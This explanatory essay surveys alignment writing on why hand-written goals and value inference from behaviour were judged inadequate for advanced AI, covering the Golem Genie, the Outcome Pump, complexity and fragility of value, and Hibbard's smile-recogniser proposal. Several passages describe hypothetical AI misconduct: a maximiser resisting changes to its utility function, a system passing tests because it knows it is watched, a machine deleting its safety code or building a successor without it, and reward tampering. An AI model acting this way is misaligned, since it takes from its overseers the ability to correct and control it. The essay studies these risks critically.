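# Why writing down human values and inferring them from behaviour were both judged inadequate for aligning advanced AI

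## Two ways to give a machine human values

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. One of its oldest questions is where those goals should come from. A program that sorts invoices needs no account of human values, because people decide when to run it and what to do with the result. But if a machine makes its own plans, over long periods and with large effects, somebody has to give it a standard for telling good results from bad ones.

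Designers could work out what people value and write it into the program, or they could have the machine work it out by watching people. Between about 2001 and 2018, a small group of writers on advanced AI examined both ideas and judged them inadequate. Many of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute. They rejected the first idea more firmly than the second. Most of them thought that behaviour is useful evidence of what people value, but that it is not enough on its own and should not be taken at face value.

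### Goals as numbers

Nearly all of this writing assumes that a machine's goal takes the form of a score. Take a controller that runs the heating in a house. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes: say 10 for a warm house and a small gas bill, 7 for a warm house and a large bill, and 0 for a cold house. When the controller cannot be sure what a plan will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the plan's expected utility:

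EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

Running the boiler all evening guarantees a warm house and a large bill, so that plan scores 7. Running it for two hours and relying on the walls to hold the heat might give an 80% chance of a warm house with a small bill and a 20% chance of a cold one, for an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. An *optimiser*, a system that searches for the action or plan with the highest score under its goal, would choose the two-hour plan.

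A *reward function* scores each action in each situation. A heating controller might earn two points for lighting the boiler when someone is at home and cold, and lose one for lighting it in an empty house. A learning system tries different actions and shifts towards those that bring the largest total. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, set such learners aside because a capable one might hijack its own reward function. The heating controller, for example, could tamper with the signal that carries its points and leave the house cold. They wrote instead about utility functions, which attach value to states of the world. The choice often makes little difference to the arguments about human values. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay, treats the two kinds of function as interchangeable as long as either can take past events into account.

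An ordinary thermostat is not an optimiser in this sense, because it follows two fixed rules and compares no plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, nonetheless called it the classic example of goal-oriented behaviour, since it steers the house towards 73 degrees by turning on the air conditioning at 74 and the heat at 72. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, described this contrast using Gary Drescher's terms. "Situation-action machines" follow rules about what to do when, and cope badly with unforeseen situations. "Choice machines" have utility functions over outcomes and can select a suitable action in unfamiliar circumstances. Shulman and colleagues held that a very capable machine would need a design close to a choice machine. Aligning such a machine would depend almost entirely on getting its utility function right.

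### Writing values down, or inferring them

*Direct specification* means writing a machine's goals by hand, as a formula, a moral theory or a set of rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known example. This seems like the natural approach because people program other software the same way. Designers can also read and debate a written goal before they switch the machine on. Muehlhauser and Helm did not trust any existing moral theory as a machine's goal, but they still concluded that goal designs "must be explicit to be safe".

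Part of the difficulty is translating human values into code. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so has to find a utility function that represents it. The programmer cannot keep defining English words with other English words indefinitely. Bostrom pointed out that the definition has to end in machine operations and the addresses of memory registers, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading guide to the book.

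*Value inference* means working out what people value from what they do, and giving the machine the result as its goal. The heating controller could log when the occupants turn the dial up and down, then look for the utility function that would explain those choices. A technical version, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000.

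Learning values from behaviour is appealing because nobody has to put those values into words. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compared the task to recognising a cat in a video. Writing a formal test for cats by hand is close to impossible, but a system can learn to recognise them from labelled examples. Soares had in mind labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, but the same hope applies to learning from behaviour. *What is ambitious value learning?* adds that a machine that merely copied people could at best match them, while one that had learned what they care about could achieve it better than they do.

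Even in the house, someone who goes out and forgets to turn off the heating leaves the same log entry as someone who likes coming home to a warm hall, so the controller cannot distinguish the mistake from the preference from the log alone.

### The machine these writers had in mind

This would matter little for a heating controller, because if it overheated the bedrooms, someone could turn it off and change the formula. But these writers were planning for a machine far more capable than people. By "capable" they meant having what Muehlhauser and Helm called "optimization power", the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A machine could have this ability without being honest, modest or open to moral argument. Understanding what its designers had meant would not help much either. Soares observed that people know natural selection gave them sex for reproduction,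 yet they still use contraceptives.

An imperfect goal is more dangerous in a more capable machine, because the machine can find more plans that its designers never considered. That ability also makes the machine worth building. Soares gives the example of a system told to cure cancer without harming the patient, an instruction that does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects.

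Correcting the goal afterwards might be hard, even if the machine has no survival instinct. If the programmers want to replace its utility function, the machine evaluates that change with the function it has now. Accepting the change gets a low score, because the machine would then work towards something different and the old goal would do worse. Yudkowsky (2004) concluded in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a self-modifying maximiser with a constant utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function". Bostrom also saw a problem of timing. The machine may be unable to represent any human value while it is unintelligent, and it may resist having its motives changed by the time it is superintelligent.

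Testing is less reassuring here than usual. Soares argued that if designers forget a dimension of value in training, they will probably forget it in the tests too. A system that can detect that it is being observed may also pass every test because it will be released only if it passes. Shulman and colleagues made a related point about machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial agents behave morally. Much of the field assumed that humans would stay more powerful than their machines, could test them in realistic conditions and could improve the design step by step. Any of these assumptions could fail for a superintelligence.

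Yudkowsky (2001) explained the resulting standard with a toll bridge. To be conservative, someone forecasting the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted the engineer's kind of caution, and listed among its assumptions "Get it right the first time", meaning no unrecoverable errors in the first version. So before anyone had seen it fail, a goal had to cover everything that matters and hold up under a more thorough search than the people who wrote it could carry out.

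That is a very high standard, and it depends on the assumptions. If people keep the power to stop a machine and amend its goal, an incomplete goal does far less harm. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the standard too high in any case. In remarks reprinted in *Superintelligence 20*, Davis suggested choosing a set of admirable people, now dead, and telling the machine to do nothing that they "would have mostly seriously disapproved of". This would not settle every ethical question, but Davis thought it would rule out exterminating or enslaving humanity. As Davis granted, the machine would need to understand those people very well. It would also have to act on that understanding.

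### From Good to Armstrong and Mindermann

The mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described how ever more intelligent machines might design their own successors, proposed in 1982, before MIRI existed, that a machine could learn ethics from examples. Muehlhauser and Helm quote his proposal to give the machine many cases of behaviour that people called ethical, together with discussions of ethics, from which it would form one or more consistent general theories. Because people had already judged the cases, the machine would learn from more than behaviour alone. Muehlhauser and Helm objected that it might still draw the wrong principle from a coincidence in the examples. They retold a well-known story about an army neural network that was meant to spot tanks among trees but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Soares reverses the weather in his version and calls the story a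 parable, so it is better read as an illustration than as evidence.

Two years after Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky raised a doubt about both methods. In the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, Minsky (1984) expected that people would one day state their intentions through gestures and examples and leave the programming to machines. One risk was that the machines would misread the goals, and another was that people would deceive themselves. People tell themselves that they have clear wishes and merely can't express them, but "we simply aren't made that way". A revised web version, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, adds the sentence that later writers quote: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." The copy dated October 1984 lacks this sentence, so the wording may be later, though the idea is the same. If Minsky was right, careful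 drafting will not make direct specification work, and closer observation of people's behaviour may not reveal a clear goal behind it.

Yudkowsky's 2001 book-length study treated the question as a design problem. Yudkowsky wrote that the priority was to build a machine that could learn what is good and recover from its programmers' errors, not to draw up "endless lists of proscriptions". The 2004 essay criticised the idea of programming in a few great moral principles and proposed using what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Helm asked readers to imagine a "Golem Genie" that enforces whatever moral theory it receives, to the letter, throughout the universe. Bostrom's 2014 book covered both direct specification and value learning in a survey of ways to give a machine its motives. Soares's January 2015 paper included a section headed "Valuable Goals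 Cannot Be Directly Specified". MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented the paper as the last of six setting out the institute's research agenda.

Attention then shifted to inferring values from behaviour. Later in 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even with unlimited data about a person's choices, a machine would still need a model of that person's mistakes. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed mathematically that the same behaviour fits many different combinations of values and errors, and that favouring simple explanations does not identify the right one.

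### The specification problem and the two arguments

From here on, the *specification problem* means the difficulty of stating what humans value in a form that a machine can safely optimise. Some writers use the phrase more widely. *What is ambitious value learning?* uses it for the task of defining, if only in theory, how people would want an AI system to act, so a utility function learned from data counts as a specification as much as a handwritten one does. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a survey about learning systems, likewise refers to specifying the right kind of objective function. The wider usage is reasonable because, as a commenter on the ambitious value learning essay objected, an instruction to learn from a human is not simple either. Somebody has to specify what counts as the human, and what to make of a human who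 is inconsistent.

The argument against writing human values down directly is that they have many parts, and nobody has managed to list them all. A powerful optimiser given an incomplete list will pursue what is on it at the expense of what is missing, and may destroy most of what people cared about.

The argument against inferring values from behaviour alone is that people make mistakes, act on false beliefs and give in to temptation, so their actions don't always reflect their values. To separate the values from the mistakes, a machine needs an assumption about how people go wrong, and it cannot get that assumption from behaviour alone.

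Several of these writers still recommended inference as part of the solution. Soares thought existing forms of inverse reinforcement learning did not capture the whole problem, but wrote that further work on them "may also be a good start". Muehlhauser and Helm wanted economists and AI researchers to get better at extracting preferences from behaviour and brain activity together. They hoped neuroscience would show which of the brain's several valuation systems a person would endorse on reflection, and therefore which choices to discount.

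## Why written moral theories and rules were judged incomplete

Muehlhauser and Helm thought the history of moral philosophy counted against picking the best existing moral theory and coding it into a machine as its goals. Philosophers have been proposing general accounts of right and wrong for more than two thousand years, and Muehlhauser and Helm compared this effort to the search for a definition of knowledge. Many philosophers since Plato had held that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described cases in 1963 that fit the definition but don't seem to be knowledge. Every replacement has also run into counterexamples.

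Moral theories have run into counterexamples too. If pleasure is all that matters, people ought to plug themselves into a machine that stimulates it. If people must always keep their promises, someone on the way to a promised lunch ought to drive past a car crash without helping the victim. Philosophers have responded with more sophisticated theories, and critics have found counterexamples to those as well. Muehlhauser and Helm called this cycle a "moral theory merry-go-round".

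### The Golem Genie

A flawed moral theory usually does limited damage when people apply it, because they stop once the results look absurd. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined an unstoppably powerful genie that would keep applying a theory whatever the results. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when someone must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce those principles throughout the universe until the end of time, and nobody can amend them. If nobody has a complete set ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent theory that anyone proposes.

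Muehlhauser and Helm expected any existing moral theory to have bad results if the Golem Genie followed it, for two reasons. The genie has the "superpower" to reshape the physical world, so it can use very efficient methods that no human would expect. Its "literalness" means that it acts on the exact wording of its principles and doesn't use common sense to fill the gaps. The genie is named after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows its orders exactly. In a version by the novelist Terry Pratchett, the golem polishes a dish until the dish is as thin as paper.

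The genie stands for a machine far more capable than people. Muehlhauser and Helm described common sense as a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind might lack.

### Pleasure, suffering and desire

They then asked what such a machine would do if its goal were a particular moral theory. Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. The machine's behaviour would depend on how its programmers defined pleasure, and they might take their definition from neuroscience. Some researchers think pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine with this definition could use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to everything people feel. It could also rewire their brains so that lying motionless on the ground gave them just as much pleasure.

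A broader definition of pleasure might count any reward signal, in a brain or a computer. The machine could then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each maximizing its own signal. Muehlhauser and Helm expected most readers to dislike these worlds, and took that reaction as evidence that people value things besides pleasure.

Negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering, was also judged inadequate. A machine with that goal could painlessly kill everyone, since no humans would be left to suffer.

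Having a machine satisfy people's desires looks more promising because it leaves people to decide what matters, but the machine might find it easier to change the desires than to fulfil them. Muehlhauser and Helm required that what people want should actually happen, which rules out deceiving people but not changing what they want. People's preferences are often inconsistent, so they cannot all be satisfied. Different people's desires also conflict, as when two people both want to win the same election. The machine could remove both difficulties by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Programmers could forbid the rewiring, but they would then be relying on a written rule again.

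### Rules outside and inside the goal

Rules can forbid the worst actions, which makes them look safer than a quantity to maximise, but they have problems familiar from Asimov's robot stories. Two rules can conflict, forcing the machine to break one, and a set of rules can fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule can be impossible to follow. A machine ordered never to harm humans has no permitted option if every available action, including doing nothing, will harm someone.

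Designers could address some of these problems by ranking the rules and adding a default. Muehlhauser and Helm had a more general objection, whose form depends on whether the rules are outside the machine's goal or part of it.

Suppose a machine's goal is to make as much steel as possible, and a separate piece of code blocks any action that would harm a human. Because the goal counts only steel, the rule is an obstacle to it. A sufficiently capable machine could delete the code, build a second machine without it, or look for harmful actions that the code fails to block. To prevent this, the people who wrote the rule would have to out-think a machine more capable than themselves.

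Designers could instead make the rule against harming humans part of the machine's goal, so that harming them lowers its score. The machine would then have no reason to remove the rule, because avoiding harm would be one of its aims. But the designers would have to define "harm" and "humans". If harm means pain in the nervous system, the machine could obey by numbing everyone. If it means leaving anyone worse off in any way, almost every action is harmful, including opening a shop that takes customers from another.

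The objection to rules outside the machine's goal depends heavily on how capable the machine is. Safety cut-outs work on industrial robots in factories because the robots cannot rewrite their own software or build replacements. The objection to rules within the goal also applies to less capable machines, because a machine only has to search well enough to find the cases where the goal's definition is wrong.

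Muehlhauser and Helm did not claim to have ruled out every moral theory. They listed more than a dozen that they had no space to examine, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories and W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, and invited readers to run the test themselves. They rejected some theories based on desires but went on to recommend another, which relies on what people would want under better conditions.

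### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) considers whether an ordinary, practical request would be safer than a philosopher's theory, using a request that nobody would dispute. A person in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. They have a device called an Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine and repeatedly resets time until it gets an outcome it is set to accept.

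The user controls the pump by giving each outcome a probability of causing a reset. Outcomes that are less likely to cause one become more likely to happen:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (1 − reset probability of A) / (1 − reset probability of B)

If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds of a fair coin landing tails go from 1:1 to 99:1. The pump has no mind and does not understand English, so the user holds up a photograph to identify the mother and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building.

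The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which meets the request because she is now far from the building. This can happen even if a rescue was originally much more likely. Suppose firefighters had one chance in 100 of carrying her to the pavement, and the gas main had one chance in 100,000 of exploding and throwing her much farther. If the greater distance makes the explosion 10,000 times as likely to escape a reset, it is now ten times as likely as the rescue.

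The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to cause a reset. The button is meant to steer the pump away from outcomes that would upset the user. In the story, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it. The safeguard works only if someone presses the button, so it does not rule out this future.

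Yudkowsky then supposes that the user adds a patch against explosions that makes a reset almost certain if the building's materials spread over too large a volume. This time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could add more patches for falls, crumbling walls, and rescuers who arrive after the fire to remove a body. But people judge ways of leaving a building by imagining what would happen, not by checking a stored list of bad ones, and the user is trying to write down all of those judgements in advance.

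The user also wants much more than for the mother to be outside, or even alive. They want her to escape without burns, to leave with a firefighter rather than in the grip of a giant purple monster, and not to end up alone on a desert island. They would accept the death of the family dog if that were the only way to save her, but would rather the dog lived too. The original request included none of this because a human rescuer would not need to be told. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A note added in 2024 explains that the claim concerns what a machine would have to want, not what it could understand.

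People who make such requests may not notice the gaps, because they think only of solutions they would use themselves. Yudkowsky gives an example from biology, where some early biologists expected that selection for small groups would produce animals that limited their breeding. When researchers imposed this selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved to be cannibals that ate immature females in particular.

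The Outcome Pump is better evidence than the Golem Genie in one respect, because no moral theory counts the mother's death as a successful rescue. But the user had only moments to write the instruction and used a single measurement, so the story doesn't show how well a careful team with plenty of time would do.

### The argument in premises

Behind both thought experiments is an argument with three premises:

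1. Whether an outcome is good depends on many separate features of it.
2. No short formula generates all of those features.
3. Designers cannot list all of the features in advance.

If these claims are all true, a goal that designers write by hand will leave something out. The claim about formulas matters because if a long list of good things all followed from one principle, designers could write down that principle and let the machine work out the rest.

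Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a list by the philosopher William Frankena to support the claim that human values have many separate features. The list covers things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, a fair distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, peace, novelty and a good reputation.

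Arbital considers what a powerful machine would do if happiness were its only goal, in response to the objection that most of these matter only because they make people happy. A machine with few other options might give people a little more freedom, because that often makes them a little happier. A machine with better options could set a large number of brains to maximum happiness and ignore freedom. Anyone who thinks this leaves out something important must value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

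The list still doesn't show how many separate values there are. Some entries, such as truth and knowledge, overlap, and a better theory might combine others.

The thesis of *complexity of value* holds that no short formula would generate what humans value. A standard measure of this kind of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Yudkowsky argued that the program for all the judgements a person would make is finite but very long.

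Arbital gives the example of programmers trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulated world. The programmers explain that relationships should be with real people, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmers' answers contains something the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

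Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid snakes, yet people later used those brains to work out how the planets move. Arbital attributes this to a few simple principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and updating on evidence, that apply to every factual question. Values may have no comparable core of principles, in which case a machine that handles many moral problems correctly could still get an unfamiliar one badly wrong.

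Arbital also gives a mathematical reason to expect that no short formula for human values exists. There are far more long strings of data than short programs, so most long strings have no short program that produces them. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ of all possible 1,000-byte strings can be compressed to 990 bytes. But this calculation applies to strings picked at random, which human values were not. The digits of π, for example, look random, but a short program can print any number of them.

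A short program for human values might exist but be useless. Arbital considers a simple program that re-runs evolutionary histories until it finds a species similar to humanity. This would count as a short description of human values because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs. Arbital excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. The thesis must therefore be limited to the claim that designers have no reliable way to find a short goal that would produce good results and be acceptable to run.

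Yudkowsky compared listing everything in advance to programming a chess computer with a move for every possible position. There is also psychological evidence that people have limited access to their own reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a participant the other photograph, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few participants noticed the switch, and some gave reasons such as "I like her smile" even when the woman they had chosen was not smiling. If people invent reasons for a choice they made moments ago, they may not be able to list their values accurately by thinking about them.

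Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, was less convinced. Grace noted that in the usual examples, a writer spends an hour on the mistakes that a more ignorant person might make. If a hundred people instead spent a hundred years on a very detailed description, Grace could imagine the result being close to what people want, though not exactly right. This is a stronger objection to the examples than to the premise that no list will be complete, because even that description would probably leave something out. The remaining question is whether the missing part would matter much.

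### What the counterexamples can establish

The correct moral theory might be simple even though nobody has found it. Thousands of years of failure to find it are some evidence against this, but not proof, and Arbital accepts that nobody can settle the question without first working out what makes a moral claim correct. Even then, designers would need to know they had the right theory before building it into a machine they could not correct.

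A commenter on the Arbital entry thought this made the exact degree of complexity less important. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would still not be ready to commit permanently to one written definition of that goal. The sensible policy would therefore be not to fix values by hand, whether they are complex or merely uncertain. Someone replied that complexity still matters for smaller tasks. If good and catastrophic results were easy to tell apart, designers could at least build machines for limited jobs, such as painting every car pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars.

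Another objection is that some people accept the outcomes that Muehlhauser and Helm offer as counterexamples. A consistent hedonist could say that a universe full of tiny, blissful minds would be excellent, and that people dislike the idea only because it is unfamiliar. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares a future full of "happiness machines", in constant bliss but without autonomy or growth, with one in which people live rich lives of achievement and friendship. Someone who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would think the happiness machines had lost almost everything of value, while someone who thinks only conscious experience matters would see the rich lives as a tremendous waste of resources.

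The hedonist's reply weakens the claim that the pleasure machine proves hedonism false, but it doesn't make direct specification much safer. If thoughtful people disagree this sharply about the same future, a team that builds one theory into an AI runs an enormous risk that the other is right. Even a team of convinced hedonists would have to define pleasure, and an AI given a definition based on reward signals might create trillions of minds that feel nothing.

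The intuitions may also be unreliable. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that judgements about the far future are especially prone to bias because people have little experience or theory to guide them. Muehlhauser and Helm called their examples "intuition pumps" and turned to psychology for stronger evidence, but that evidence makes the intuitions look weaker too. If people cannot explain why they chose one of two faces, their reactions to a universe of tiny minds may not be a good guide to what they value. The burning building example largely avoids this problem because people have plenty of experience with fires and injuries.

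Given these objections, the argument against handwritten goals is stronger as a warning to designers than as a claim about moral truth. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) describes the problem of giving AI the right goals as solvable, though not simply, and recommends that machines learn human values in detail. Arbital limits the argument to goals that designers write in directly, and leaves open whether a machine could learn the right goal from people.

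### Whether a small omission is a disaster

*Fragility of value* is the thesis that getting one dimension of value wrong can destroy most of the value of an outcome. It needs its own argument, because even a long list of values could be robust to errors and omissions. If human values were like a shopping list, a machine that missed one item in twenty would still get most of what people wanted.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) gave three examples of how serious it could be to leave out a single human value. A machine that had almost every human value except a dislike of repetition might spend the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. A machine might also produce the feelings of discovery and love without any real discoveries or lovers. Or it might make real discoveries with no one conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was not sure this was possible. He claimed only that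 more than one omission would be this serious, not that every omission would. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he ranked sympathy, boredom and consciousness highest among the values whose loss would do the most harm.

Whether a single omission can do so much damage depends on how the values combine. Suppose an outcome has five good features, each scored from 0 to 1, and four score 1 while the fifth scores 0. The outcome is worth 0.8 if its value is the average of the scores, but 0 if its value is their product.

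MacAskill and Moorhouse explore the second possibility with a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5. Most futures in the model score very badly, with three-quarters below about 0.034.

Multiplication seems right for consciousness, since pleasure and friendship may be worth little if nobody experiences them. It is less convincing for beauty, since an ugly future that had everything else would be worse but hardly worthless. The model also cannot represent futures that are worse than nothing, as *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an online response, points out. For example, humanity might spread suffering wild animals across the universe. Allowing for such futures would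 make some mistakes even worse than the model suggests.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also classify moral views as "fussy" if few futures come close to the best that humanity could achieve, and "easygoing" if many do. On some views, value rises in proportion to the resources put to good use. These are fussy because even a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way would use only one of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. On other views, there is a ceiling on how much value good things can add. Many of these are also fussy, because once the good things are near the ceiling, even a tiny proportion of bad things can cancel much of their value. MacAskill and Moorhouse find only a narrow group of easygoing views, and think those have serious problems.

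This is probably the most thorough recent argument that near misses lose much of the future's value, but it supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by comparing gambles. They count a future as less than half as valuable as an ideal one if a 50-50 gamble between the ideal future and extinction would be better than getting the lesser future for certain. A peaceful solar system with a hundred billion happy, free people could fall below that line and still be a wonderful place to live, whereas Yudkowsky was predicting a future so dull that nobody would mourn its loss.

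A more direct test is to start with the right values, introduce an error and work out the result. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) did this mathematically in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their simplest model, the world has a fixed number of possible states, and people give each one a value from 0 to 1. The machine's goal also gives each state a value, and designers can guarantee only that no more than a certain fraction of these values are wrong. Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic if enough optimisation for it always drives human value to its lowest possible level.

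They prove that if people consider no state perfect, a single error can be enough. Their example is a machine that controls two railway switches, with one train approaching each of them:

| Result | Value to people | Value in the machine's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

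The machine's goal is right about three of the four results, but the crash has the highest score, so a strong optimiser will cause it. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and an error in just one could have the same effect. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophe would take more errors, because the goal would have to undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue a terrible one. With 1,000 perfect states out of a million, that would take at least 1,001 errors.

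The theorem shows that a nearly correct goal can be catastrophic, but not that most nearly correct goals are. If the machine's only mistake had been to value the straight routes at 0.6, it would have chosen the result worth 0.7 to people, and the mistake would have done little harm. The theorem also describes what happens as optimisation becomes unlimited. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should consider limiting how hard a machine optimises.

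They also report a dispute about what kind of error to study. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled goals that leave out one attribute of human value, and found conditions under which every such goal is catastrophic. In 2026 Neth objected that a goal could also include every attribute but combine them too simply. Cross and colleagues found conditions under which such goals can be catastrophic too.

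Grace had raised a similar doubt about Yudkowsky's examples, which leave out whole values such as consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face without mentioning nostrils, whereas a description that included everything but got some proportions wrong might still produce something recognisably like a face. Grace also questioned the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values for ever. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting them, and the outcome would depend on whether the corrections kept pace with the systems' influence. One commenter agreed that this was the central disagreement, but expected any maximiser to find and exploit the flaws in its model of human morality.

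## How strong optimisation exploits what a goal leaves out

A machine can exploit a flaw in its goal only if one of its available plans uses that flaw. The heating controller's goal scores warmth and the size of the gas bill but omits fresh air. This does no harm while the controller can only switch the boiler on and off, because its best plan is still to run the boiler for two hours, for an expected score of 8. But if the occupants also connect it to the windows and air vents, it can seal the house to keep the heat in. This plan scores 10 because it guarantees a warm house and a small bill, but it leaves everyone breathing stale air.

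Russell (2014) described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. In the house example, ventilation is the unconstrained variable and zero is its extreme value. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

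The argument has three premises:

1. The goal leaves out something that people value.
2. Sacrificing some of it raises the score.
3. The machine's search is wide enough to find that trade.

The second premise can fail, so Russell was right to write "often". A controller whose goal ignores the colour of the front door has no reason to repaint it, because paint affects neither the temperature nor the bill. But many things people value need space, energy, materials or somebody's time, and a machine could usually use those for its own goal. Only the third premise depends on the machine's strength.

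Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats the intention behind it. Soares wrote that this happens because the goal lacks information about everything that matters. He rejected the idea, which the phrase can suggest, that the machine twists its instructions on purpose.

Tests on a weak system may not reveal what its goal leaves out. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, discusses this problem using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. The essay distinguishes four ways this can happen and suggests that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. In the last, called adversarial, something manipulates the measure. If the manipulation comes from the system's own search, it won't show up until that search is powerful enough.

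### Hibbard's proposal

One of the most discussed examples began as a plan for making AI safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling very intelligent machines with laws like Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines something like love for humans instead. Engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy.

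Soares objected that the best way to produce a lot of recognised happiness would be to build a vast number of cheap animatronic figures that imitate happy people. He asked readers to consider three quantities: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all of human experience, anything that looked like a happy person was a person about two metres tall. Hibbard's goal rewards only the number of such objects, and that number can be highest only if the objects are small and have little moral worth.

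Some invented numbers show how far the machine would go. Suppose it has 100 units of material, that a person takes 1 unit and that a smiling model takes 0.01. The material could make 100 people or 10,000 models. If the machine makes p people and turns the rest of the material into models, and everyone smiles, the count is:

smiles = p + 100 × (100 − p) = 10,000 − 99p

Each person reduces the machine's count by 99 smiles, so the count is highest when there are no people. Replacing the last person with models adds as many smiles as replacing the first, so the machine never has enough models. Soares pointed to a similar theorem in linear programming, where the maximum lies at a corner of the range of possibilities. Many real trade-offs have diminishing returns, so the best plan can lie between the extremes.

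Mentioning people in the goal would not necessarily save them. If the goal gave 50 points for each person and 1 for each model, material that could make either 100 people or 10,000 models would be worth 5,000 points as people and 10,000 as models. The machine would make people only if each one was worth more than 100 points.

Hibbard saw part of this danger in 2001. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, since that might reward the machine for the deaths of unhappy people. Yudkowsky raised the objection about imitations in a 2006 draft chapter, asking whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) replied in the email *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would not mistake such pictures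 for people. By then he had also replaced the fixed recogniser with one that would keep learning and check its model of human happiness against the humans it currently recognised. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and quoted both the proposal and the reply in *Magical Categories*.

Soares overstated what Hibbard conceded when he wrote in a footnote that Hibbard "has since acknowledged this flaw". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted to a different error, which was that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiling faces was wrong, though he now called it moot.

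The error Hibbard did admit is harder to fix, and goals based on satisfying people's desires have the same flaw. A better recogniser would reject the models, but it would accept people who had been altered to be content, because they really would be content. The goal leaves out whether people had any say in what they became, and recognising happiness more accurately doesn't add that.

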